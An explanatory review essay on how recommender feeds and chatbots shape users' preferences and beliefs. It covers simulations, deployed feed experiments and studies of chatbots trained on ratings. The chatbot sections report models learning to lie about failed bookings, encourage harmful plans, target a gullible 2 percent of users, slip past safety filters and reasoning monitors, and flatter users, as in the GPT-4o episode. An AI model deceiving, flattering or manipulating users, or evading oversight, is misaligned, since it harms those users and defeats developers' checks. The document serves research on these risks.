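The numbers above come from training and testing with full access to the simulated users. A real company would have to rely on the learned model for both. When Carroll and colleagues trained a penalized recommender only on the model's imaginary users, it scored 15.52 with the "real" ones, almost as good as the 16.05 achieved with full access.

The model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated a sum of 8.91 for the unpenalized long-horizon recommender, but the true sum was 6.33. When that recommender had also been trained on the model, the estimate was 7.17 and the true sum was 3.36. The estimates for penalized recommenders were much closer and slightly too low. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overrated the ones a company would most want to catch, probably because they lead users into states that the historical records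 rarely cover.

Carroll and colleagues also chose the environment so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences, and they say that not every real setting will have this property. Nearly all the simulated users started with similar tastes, and users had to choose something from every feed and could never leave. The simulation left out beliefs about the world, which also affect real preferences. The whole method depends on the assumed choice model, so if people click on things they don't value, the network will infer preferences they don't have.

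The random feed is a questionable stand-in for no influence. In the simulation it also changed people's preferences, moving them from 130° toward 80°, though without a purpose. On a real platform, a random sample would reflect what creators had uploaded, and creators make what earlier recommenders rewarded. People shown random uploads would also probably close the app, so the most natural development of their preferences would involve using the platform less.

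### Holding preferences still

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, work out mathematically what it takes to leave preferences where they are. In their model, people move toward content they like and away from content they dislike. With p for the user's preferences and q for the recommended item, the rule is

new p = p + η (p·q) q, rescaled to length 1

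where η is the size of each nudge. If p·q, the user's affinity for the item, is positive, they will like the item more next time.

This makes it almost trivially easy to please people. A recommender only has to find one item that the user doesn't dislike and keep showing it. If η is 0.2 and the affinity starts at 0.2, it reaches 0.78 after ten viewings and 0.99 after twenty. High ratings therefore say little about how well the recommender understood the person to begin with. If everyone gets the item nearest to their own taste, groups of users with varied preferences all end up at the same few items. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. (The model leaves out boredom, which they note would push the other way.)

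They then reward the recommender for the affinity between the user's present and initial preferences instead of for p·q, so it does best when the two stay equal. Repeating the closest available item fails because it slowly shifts the user's preferences toward that item. A random mixture can succeed because the shifts cancel out. If a user's taste points to 0° and the platform has items at 30° on either side, tossing a coin between them keeps the taste near 0°. Preserving the user's taste this way keeps their affinity for what they see at about 0.87, whereas repeating one item would eventually have brought it close to 1.

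The coin toss doesn't work with items 60° to either side of the user's taste. A user who drifts slightly left likes the left item more and the right item less, and each viewing widens the gap until they like one and dislike the other. The platform therefore needs enough content near the user's taste. Dean and Morgenstern's guarantee also requires each nudge to be smaller than the last, as it might be for people who become more settled in their views. The recommender must know or work out what the user liked at the start. Working that out is awkward because every item shown as a test also changes the user's preferences.

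### When growth counts as damage

A recommender that kept users' preferences fixed would serve them poorly, because people listen to unfamiliar music partly in the hope of coming to like it. The objective used by Carroll and colleagues doesn't distinguish a listener who comes to love opera through a recommender's careful introduction from one who slides into conspiracy videos. In both cases, the initial self would not have enjoyed the result, and a random feed would not have led there. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalize harmless changes, and say they don't want a system that actively tries to keep preferences static. Including engagement in the objective reduces the penalty but doesn't help distinguish good changes from bad ones.

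A new user's preferences may not deserve protection either. They could come from an addiction or from years on another platform, and a recommender that preserved them would preserve the effects of that addiction or platform.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a budget for influence instead of a penalty on all of it. The budget limits the distance between the preferences expected under the system and those expected under a baseline, both at each step and in total over time. The baseline can vary with the setting, so for an educational system it might be what a human tutor would have done. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention falls short where existing preferences reflect harm such as addiction or discrimination.

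A budget that lets a recommender shift someone's tastes toward opera also lets it shift them just as far toward conspiracy videos. The formula also compares averages, so a system equally likely to push someone far left or far right could pass without using any of its budget. Kanwal and Tran combine the budget with other constraints, including one that forbids making people's factual beliefs less accurate, which would help with the conspiracy videos. They present all this as a sketch and leave open how to measure most of it.

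It is also possible to name the harm. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model a platform that never recommends harmful content, but whose users can ignore its suggestions and find such content elsewhere:

chance of harm = (1 − chance of accepting a recommendation) × (harmful share of what the user would choose elsewhere)

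If users' tastes are fixed, the last factor is fixed too, and maximizing clicks also minimizes harm. Adding a penalty for harm, however large, then doesn't change the best policy. But if people's tastes move toward whatever they choose, the last factor can rise. For example, a harmless but violent film may increase someone's appetite for the kind of film the platform won't show. In a simulation that started from real film data, policies that accounted for these changes in taste did up to 77 percent better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm.

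This approach leaves users free to develop any taste that isn't on the list of harms. But it also rewards the recommender for steering them away from content that somebody else has classed as harmful. Many people would accept that for films that parental guidelines flag, but they might feel differently about political opinions.

### From simulated users to real ones

Some recent work fits parts of these models to data from real platforms. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, explains the basic difficulty, which is telling whether past choices cause later ones or people have different tastes to begin with. Someone who watches three horror films in a row may have acquired the taste from the first, or may always have had it. Economists try to separate the two explanations with models that allow for both.

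The simulation by Carroll and colleagues made this easier than it would be in practice. Half of its records came from feeds picked at random, and most of the rest came from feeds with an even mix of content. Real records come mainly from recommenders that showed people what they were predicted to like, such as horror films for likely horror fans.

The average taste of a platform's users can also change without any individual's taste changing. *Stay or Stray* (2026) reports that, on a commercial music service, the rate at which users left was closely correlated with how well the service matched their preferences. If jazz fans get poor recommendations and leave, the remaining users will like pop more on average. In a model that tracks only averages, this would look like a shift in individual preferences.

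Some recommender systems already forecast how their recommendations will change people's behaviour. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes one by Maystre and colleagues that combines a prediction of whether a user will briefly try an item with a "stickiness" model, which forecasts how strong a listening habit the user will form with it. The system uses the forecast to promote lasting habits, on the theory that these make people more satisfied in the long run. A company could use the same kind of forecast to flag changes for review, as Carroll and colleagues recommend.

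Pinterest has gone further in rewarding change. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that the company has deployed rewards for longer-term engagement, including one for getting people to use the site beyond their established interests. In experiments on live users, these rewards consistently improved engagement and retention. Someone who came for recipes and took up woodworking might be grateful, or might come to regret the hours. Pinterest's reward would count the new interest as a success in both cases, while the safe-shift measure would count it against Pinterest in both unless a random feed would also have led there.

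## Evidence from deployed recommendation feeds

Simulated recommenders learn to change users' tastes when that raises their reward. Discussions of real feeds often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that feeds affect people, that ranking by engagement gives people content they say they don't want, and that a recommender has learned to change its users because doing so raises its reward. Experiments on real users support the first two claims. None of them tests the third and strongest claim, although several companies have described objectives that could produce such behaviour.

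### What platforms train their recommenders to do

Google researchers have described three YouTube systems trained to increase more than the next click. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes one that used a reinforcement learning method, which makes a recommendation more likely if a lot of reward followed it. The reward covered the user's activity over 4 to 10 hours. Changing the training to help the system choose a whole page of videos, instead of a single best one, raised viewing time by 0.85 percent. But both versions in each test had the same reward, so the tests can't isolate the longer horizon's effect on users.

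*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compared two planning horizons. For three weeks, a small share of users got a homepage ranked by expected engagement over the following days, while others got the existing homepage, ranked by immediate engagement. Sessions with the long-horizon system had significantly more engagement time.

The simulation in the same paper illustrates why a company might want this. Simulated users start with 200 units of time and can see a video's topic, but not its quality, before choosing it. An average video on the best topic uses up about 0.8 units and one on the worst topic about 7.2, so attractive but poor videos end the session early. Nothing in a myopic system's objective discourages such clickbait. The best long-horizon system got 5 percent more engagement than the myopic one and recommended better videos.

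Watching a video can also change a simulated user's interest in its topic. Ie and colleagues included this effect so that the recommender could gain by nudging users toward topics with better videos. That may be kind, but it also gives the recommender an incentive to influence what users want. The live test measured only engagement, so nobody knows whether real users' interests changed.

The most recent of the three systems ranks videos on YouTube's watch page, its homepage and Shorts. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, give each video the score

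(chance of clicking ÷ chance of either clicking or leaving) × lift

where lift is the future reward expected if the user clicks on the video, minus the future reward expected if they leave the page without clicking. The main reward is "user satisfaction on watches". The first version beat the previous system by 0.21 percent on a long-term measure of satisfaction, and a better model of clicking and leaving added 0.66 percent. When Wu and colleagues set the value of leaving to zero, the watch page's own contribution rose by 0.2 percent, but the total for YouTube fell by 0.46 percent.

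Lift includes everything that happens after the click, so a video can score well because it was good or because it left the user wanting more of the kind of video YouTube has plenty of. The formula does not distinguish between the two.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, trains for how soon people come back. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, minimize

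Σ γ^(i−1) T_i, summing over sessions i = 1, 2, 3, ...

where T_i is the time between the end of session i and the user's next visit. With γ at 0.95, the gap that follows a session twenty visits from now still counts 36 percent as much as the next one. (The training also rewards watch time and interactions such as likes.) In a live comparison with an older tuning method, people were opening the app 0.45 percent more often after 100 days. The number of daily users was up 0.2 percent and next-day retention 0.05 percent. These gains sound tiny, but *KuaiFormer* (2024), which describes another part of Kuaishou's system, puts the daily audience at 400 million, and 0.2 percent of that is 800,000 people.

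Cai and colleagues say that retention reflects satisfaction. It would also reflect a habit that the user wanted to break.

Other platforms also optimise over long horizons, and do so in other parts of the recommendation system. Meta's *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) favours recommendations that lead to more engagement later, in the kind of system that places online advertising. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses the total reward from a session to train the stage that picks candidates from a large catalogue. Platforms have a commercial motive to increase engagement. According to *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which studies a short-video platform with over 400 million daily users, the platform's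 revenue depends so heavily on app usage that total engagement is its central business metric.

Short horizons are still in use, though. According to *Impatient Bandits*, it is common in the industry to predict how likely a user is to engage briefly with each item, then show the items with the highest predicted likelihood.

### Feeds can change opinions

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, reports three laboratory experiments from the early 2010s, two with television programmes and one with jokes. People saw a system's predicted rating before giving their own, and their ratings moved toward the prediction. The prediction may have changed how much they enjoyed the programme or joke, or only how they used the scale. Either way, a recommender that learns from ratings is partly learning from its own earlier predictions.

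For political opinions, the best evidence comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, users of X could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one showing only accounts they followed. The researchers paid US users to spend about seven weeks on a feed chosen at random, and 4,965 people completed the study. Since they knew which feed each person had used before, they could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off. These are the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who kept their old feed:

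| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Of the results in the table, only the first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant. People who switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president than those who stayed off it.

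The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists and far fewer by news organizations, which supplied 11 percent of posts instead of 27 percent. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this explains why switching it off changed so little: the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed, and those accounts kept appearing in the chronological feed. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram also found no political effect from replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed. That result now looks like weak evidence that algorithms have no influence, because all the participants had been using one for years.

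The asymmetry is somewhat uncertain. Only about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it themselves, so they may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't capture.

Hostility between parties didn't change in this experiment, but it did in one that targeted hostile posts directly. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer toward the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. Seeing the posts also immediately made people sadder and angrier. Because the researchers chose which posts to promote, the experiment shows that a feed's ranking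 can change people's feelings, but it doesn't test whether X's own objective leads its ranking to do this.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking picked for people with the tweets they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets that attacked the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected for them.

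This is good evidence that what people engage with differs from what they say they want, at least for politics. The difference can arise without anyone's preferences changing. People have conflicting wants, and someone may reply to every insulting tweet they see and still wish they hadn't seen it. A recommender that selects tweets by predicted replies will keep showing them such tweets, whether or not it can change what they want later.

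A system rewarded only for immediate results can also behave in ways that look like a scheme. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) considers a system whose only reward is that people open its notifications now. Its best policy is to send every notification, because sending one always adds some chance of an open. It would send forty a day even if each one brought the user closer to turning notifications off, though the user may suspect that the app is trying to get them hooked.

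Content producers can also change what a feed shows. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) deals with platforms where producers change what they make according to how their earlier work did. If angry videos do well this month, producers will make more of them, and the feed will show more of them next month even if its ranking rule stays the same. Viewers may acquire a taste for anger along the way. A researcher who measured only the viewers' tastes and the feed would then see the same pattern that a manipulative recommender produces.

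### Looking for a learned strategy

Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a test for user tampering that requires a comparison group whose preferences the recommender can't affect. Companies can't recruit such users, so the group has to be simulated.

A feasible substitute would be to randomly assign people to recommenders that differ only in their horizon, run them for months, and measure people's tastes before and after by some means other than clicks. It would be strong evidence if the long-horizon group's tastes moved further, and toward tastes that earn the platform more. The evidence would be stronger still if the recommender had given up early engagement to bring about the change. Ie and colleagues used nearly this design, with the same inputs and network structure for both systems, but they measured engagement rather than tastes. Cai and colleagues also compared horizons, in a simulator built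 from user logs. Counting future sessions cut the average time to return from 2.00 days to 1.96, but this doesn't measure tastes either.

Outsiders can't run this experiment because they don't control the recommender's objective or training, but they can study its behavior with bots. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) gives several automated accounts the viewing history of the same real user and then has them behave differently, which separates the recommender's contribution from the user's own choices. Some of the bots switched from far-right to moderate videos, to measure how long the old history kept affecting recommendations. This method works well for studying how a recommender responds to a person, but it can't detect changes in the person's tastes, which matter most here, because bots have no tastes to change.

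The X experiment did measure changes in real people, but it doesn't suggest that the system changed their views as a strategy either. Such a strategy would make sense only if users with more conservative views contributed more to X's objective, and Gauthier and colleagues didn't test whether they did. The shift in opinions could simply have been a side effect of promoting popular posts, since posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. The preferences of the platform's owner are another possible explanation.

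A company can't rule out that its feed gains by changing users' tastes just by saying that its ranking is myopic. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) explains why. Suppose a platform predicts, for each video, how much the user will watch over the next month, and always shows the video with the highest prediction. The system never plans a sequence, but its predictions already include any extra viewing that comes from a change in taste. When the platform retrains the predictor on data from its latest version and deploys it again, each round improves on the last, and under mild assumptions the process ends up at the same policy as full long-horizon planning. Ie and colleagues describe their own cycle of training and deployment in much the same terms. It is therefore more useful to ask a company how long after each recommendation its training data tracks the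 user's viewing.

By that standard, the YouTube system, with a reward window of 4 to 10 hours, has little to gain from slow changes in taste, while Kuaishou's objective covers a long enough period to reward them. In the terms of the diagram test, a path runs from Kuaishou's recommendations through users' tastes to their return visits. But Kuaishou's retention policy has rather crude controls. Instead of picking videos, it sets eight weights that determine how much predicted watch time, likes, comments and so on count toward a video's rank. Adjusting these weights could be enough to move people toward more compulsive viewing, but it would be a poor way to shift someone's interest from one specific topic to another, such as from beekeeping to football.

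I don't treat the lack of a positive result as reassurance, because hardly anyone has looked for one.

 

*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025) notes that little or no published research follows users' experience of recommenders over time, or examines how long an intervention takes to work and how long its effects last. POPROX, the news platform it describes, sends its users a short survey every week. A test of whether users' tastes change would need this kind of record.

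### Surveys, buttons and chronological feeds

Platforms can narrow the gap between engagement and stated preferences by surveying users. Xu, Badam and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, use survey answers about watched items as part of the reward for a Google recommender, but such answers are scarce compared with clicks. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a day-long workshop of 18 people, including participants from seven large platforms and from universities. They concluded that non-engagement signals could do much more to help both platforms and society, but that the quantity and quality of the data limit their use. The participants' hands-on experience gives their views some weight, but these views are weaker evidence than a trial would be.

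Surveys also leave the system with an incentive to influence users. A satisfaction score depends on the user's state of mind just as a click does, and the television experiments suggest that a system can raise users' ratings by announcing high ones. When Milli and colleagues explored ranking by stated preferences, angry and partisan content declined, but the ranking may have favoured tweets that people already agreed with.

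User controls work better than their reputation might suggest, at least on YouTube. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), automated accounts watched one kind of political or antireligious video until such videos made up 20 to 37 percent of their homepages. They then tried to get rid of them:

| Action | Change in unwanted homepage videos |
|---|---|
| Clicking "Not interested" | −88% |
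| Deleting the viewing history | −77% |
| Disliking videos | −45% |
| Watching neutral videos | −38% |
| Nothing | +32% |

The bots were programmed to reject certain content and pressed the right button every time, but a person whose tastes have already shifted toward that content has no reason to press it.

So far, laws have focused more on letting people opt out. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning predictions from personal data. A chronological feed qualifies. In the X study, 76 percent of participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and those who left it didn't become measurably happier or change their political views. Opting out probably helps people most if they do it early, before the algorithm has influenced whom they follow. New York's SAFE for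 Kids Act, passed in 2024, changes the default for minors by requiring a parent's consent for feeds that the law calls addictive. Neither rule limits what a company may train its recommender to maximize for people who stay.

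## Chatbots trained to please users or given hidden aims

Companies that run chatbots also have to choose what to maximize. Users' ratings are an obvious candidate, since they cost nothing to collect and come from the people the product is for. But a chatbot has more ways to influence its users than a feed does, because it writes its own replies instead of ranking other people's videos. A company can also give a chatbot an aim directly by adding a sentence to its instructions.

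### What a thumbs-up measures

When a user presses the thumbs-up button, the rating depends on how the reply made them feel and what it led them to believe. The diagram for a chatbot trained on ratings therefore contains the same kind of path as the recommender's:

reply → user's mood and beliefs → rating

Suppose a chatbot tries to book a flight and fails. If it admits this, the annoyed user gives a thumbs-down. If it says the flight is booked, the user believes it and gives a thumbs-up. But if the user saw the same false reply and believed the booking had failed, as they would after an honest reply, they would not give a thumbs-up. By the definition from Everitt and colleagues, the chatbot therefore has an incentive to control what the user believes, even though nobody wrote down a variable for beliefs.

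A chatbot with a short horizon still has an incentive to deceive users, even though a short horizon removed the navigation app's incentive to build trust. Users rate a reply after it has already affected them, so the chatbot gains from a comforting lie even if it considers only the rating for that reply.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would produce such lies. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had other language models play its users.

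They trained it with an iterated version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). In each round, the current model holds many conversations, and the simulated users give a thumbs-up to especially good ones and a thumbs-down to especially bad ones. Training then makes replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model starts the next round. KTO suits this feedback because it can learn from ratings of single replies, whereas the usual method needs someone to compare two replies to the same prompt. The model picks up tricks without planning them, because its replies vary slightly at random and training reinforces whichever ones users liked.

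The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | What raises the rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | Support for the user's wish to take drugs, steal or hurt someone | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical tips |
| Help with a booking | No mention of the error, which the user can't see | Claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
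| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. The same happened with Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

The model gains by changing the user's mind in only some of these cases. The booking lie works by creating a false belief, and the one-sided advice works by leading people to do something that lifts their mood. In the personal and political conversations, however, users already want support or agreement, and the model gives it to them. Encouragement might well strengthen a user's wish to take drugs, but those conversations ended after one reply, so the model was not rewarded for any later change.

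Williams and colleagues set up their simulated users to reward harmful replies. They describe the setting with harmful advice as unrealistic, and their experiment included no real users. It shows what training on ratings can do if some people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal, but it doesn't measure how many people would.

### Exploiting two percent of users

Most people probably wouldn't reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues repeated the personal conversations with a mixed population, in which a small share of users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest rewarded sound advice. Each conversation began with background on the user, which included hints that the exploitable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

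Even when only 2 percent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify the exploitable users without the hint about gullibility, using other differences in the background.

A hypothetical example shows why the rarity of exploitable users offers little protection. Suppose 2 percent of users are exploitable, and they give a thumbs-up to 90 percent of encouraging replies and 30 percent of honest ones. Other users give a thumbs-up to 10 percent of encouraging replies and 80 percent of honest ones. A model that is honest with everyone gets a thumbs-up 79.0 percent of the time, and one that encourages everyone gets 11.6 percent, so a model that couldn't tell users apart would learn to be honest. A model that encourages only the exploitable users gets 80.2 percent. That gain of 1.2 points would be hard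 to notice in a company's average ratings. But encouragement is three times as likely as honesty to earn a thumbs-up from an exploitable user, and a model that can recognize these users can encourage them without lowering its ratings from anyone else. If exploitable users were rarer, the model would have fewer examples to learn from, but the same policy would still earn the most thumbs-ups.

Average scores on safety tests can hide the problem for the same reason. On public benchmarks for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language, the trained models often scored no worse than the original. When 2 percent of users were exploitable, there was no difference in scores. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, although nobody planted this one deliberately.

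Paid raters are somewhat harder to exploit than users. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user may have described themselves at length in the conversation before rating it.

### Fixes that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data. But it improved the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on them would have thought the model had become safer.

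They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles and a five-point scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version clearly worked best.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter often missed this, and users would probably miss it too. They would discover a lie about a booking when they arrived at the airport without a ticket, but if the chatbot talked them out of the trip, they may just think it gave sensible advice.

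The filter caught much of the harmful material in the personal and political settings, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline conversations that passed. A filter leaves the reward for pleasing users in place, so training favors the best-rated replies among those the filter accepts. The more strongly training optimizes for that reward, the more likely the model is to learn harmful replies that the filter can't recognize.

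Reading the model's reasoning did not help much either. When the researchers gave a trained model a private space to think before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. Its training had not involved written reasoning. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, but a monitor checking it for stated bad intentions would mostly have found good ones.

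### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The closest thing to a test on real users happened by accident in late April 2025, about five months after that study, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

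OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on users' ratings (invented numbers). Training favours flattery once the ratings have more than 40 percent of the main signal's weight.

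The episode fits the results from simulated users but doesn't confirm them, because several things changed at once and OpenAI's account includes no experiment that separates their effects. The company says only that users' ratings "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

The results of OpenAI's usual tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company later called the release the wrong decision.

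That trial was a poor way to catch this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people used the model. If a model has learned to raise its ratings by flattering people, it will look like an improvement in a trial that counts ratings.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and explain updates more fully. These measures make it more likely that someone will notice a sycophantic model before release. They don't rule out training on users' ratings, which OpenAI still describes as often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

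It also helped OpenAI that the behaviour was widespread enough to show up within days. A version that flattered only the most dependent 2 percent of users could have lasted much longer.

### What flattery does to people

Researchers told the simulated users to like flattery, but real people seem to like it too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47 percent of statements about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature. On ordinary requests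 for advice, people endorsed the action 39 percent of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often.

The models tested are from GPT-4o's generation, so these rates may not describe the models people were using by late 2026. The effect of flattery on a person probably depends less on the model than these rates do.

Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of sycophantic replies in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight turns, those who talked to the sycophantic one felt about 25 percent more strongly that they were in the right, and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were larger when people only imagined being in a conflict and read a reply about it.

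Everyone in the live experiment talked to a chatbot, so part of the gap may come from the other chatbot making people doubt themselves. The results show that it matters which chatbot people talk to, but not how either compares with thinking the quarrel over alone.

People also preferred the chatbot that flattered them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the same study, reports these effects from the live chats, after adjusting for personality, attitudes to AI and other traits:

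| Rating | Effect of sycophancy, in points on the scale |
|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +0.38 |
| Trust in the chatbot's performance | +0.30 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.31 |
| Wish to use it again | +0.51 |

Training on any of these ratings would reward sycophancy. The last one also casts doubt on OpenAI's first diagnosis, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A reward for return visits, like Kuaishou's, covers a longer period but could favour flattery even more. However, people who want to come back after one chat may not keep coming back for months, and they may tire of constant praise. Ratings that people give weeks later, when they know whether the friendship survived, might favour flattery less.

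Flattery had similar effects on people's judgement whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and whether the researchers said it came from a person or an AI.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

Instructions alone, without special training, can make a chatbot mislead people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying far more than they needed or blaming themselves for a conflict. People rated the options before and after discussing them with an AI adviser.

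One adviser tried to help. Another had a hidden aim of steering people toward a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a set of established psychological tactics:

| | Helpful adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 32% | 5% | 4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 13% | 42% | 42% |
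| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28% | 12% | 13% |

(The paper's abstract gives 36 and 62 percent instead of 28 and 61 for harmful purchases.)

The tactics made almost no difference to people's choices. A model given only the aim could persuade people without being told how. In the purchase scenarios, the tactics may have made the manipulation easier to notice. Unprompted, 29 percent of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the adviser given tactics, compared with 13 percent for the adviser given only the aim. Even so, most people described both manipulative advisers as helpful.

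These people had no money at stake and may have deferred to the adviser more readily than they would have in a shop. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) used questions closer to the ones people really ask chatbots. Its 1,035 participants picked a question about work, money, privacy, health or relationships. They rated a related belief from 0 to 100, talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the belief again.

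Some of the chatbots had hidden aims, which came in harmful and prosocial versions. For example, a chatbot might try to make a lonely user depend on it, or encourage them to seek support from people they knew. With shopping questions, it might push sponsored products or point out cheaper ones. Half of the chatbots also received a profile of the user's personality, values and circumstances. These are the average changes in belief, counted as positive if they moved toward the aim:

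| | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| Prosocial aim | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| No hidden aim | 3.5 | −0.5 |

Only the two shifts under harmful aims are clearly different from zero. Shen and colleagues point out that many people may already have agreed with the prosocial statements and so could not agree much more. The results therefore don't show that chatbots are better at persuading people of harmful things than of good ones. A fair comparison would need statements that people believed equally at the start.

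Individual changes varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 22 points in every group, so many people with a harmful adviser moved very little or moved away from its aim.

The profiles made no significant difference. This is compatible with the finding that a trained model learns to target particular users, because the two models had different information. GPT-4o had to infer from a profile what would work on someone, while the model in the training experiment had ratings from thousands of conversations showing which users rewarded which replies. A company that recorded how its customers responded would have that kind of information too.

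### Detecting manipulation

Shen and colleagues first tried existing methods for detecting manipulative language, but none tracked how much people's beliefs changed. That makes sense, because a reader may dismiss an obvious appeal to fear but accept a calm, one-sided summary, and a detector that counts tactics would flag only the appeal to fear.

They then gave the conversations and people's initial ratings to four language models and had them predict the final ratings. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, so even the best model accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Including the person's profile hardly improved the predictions.

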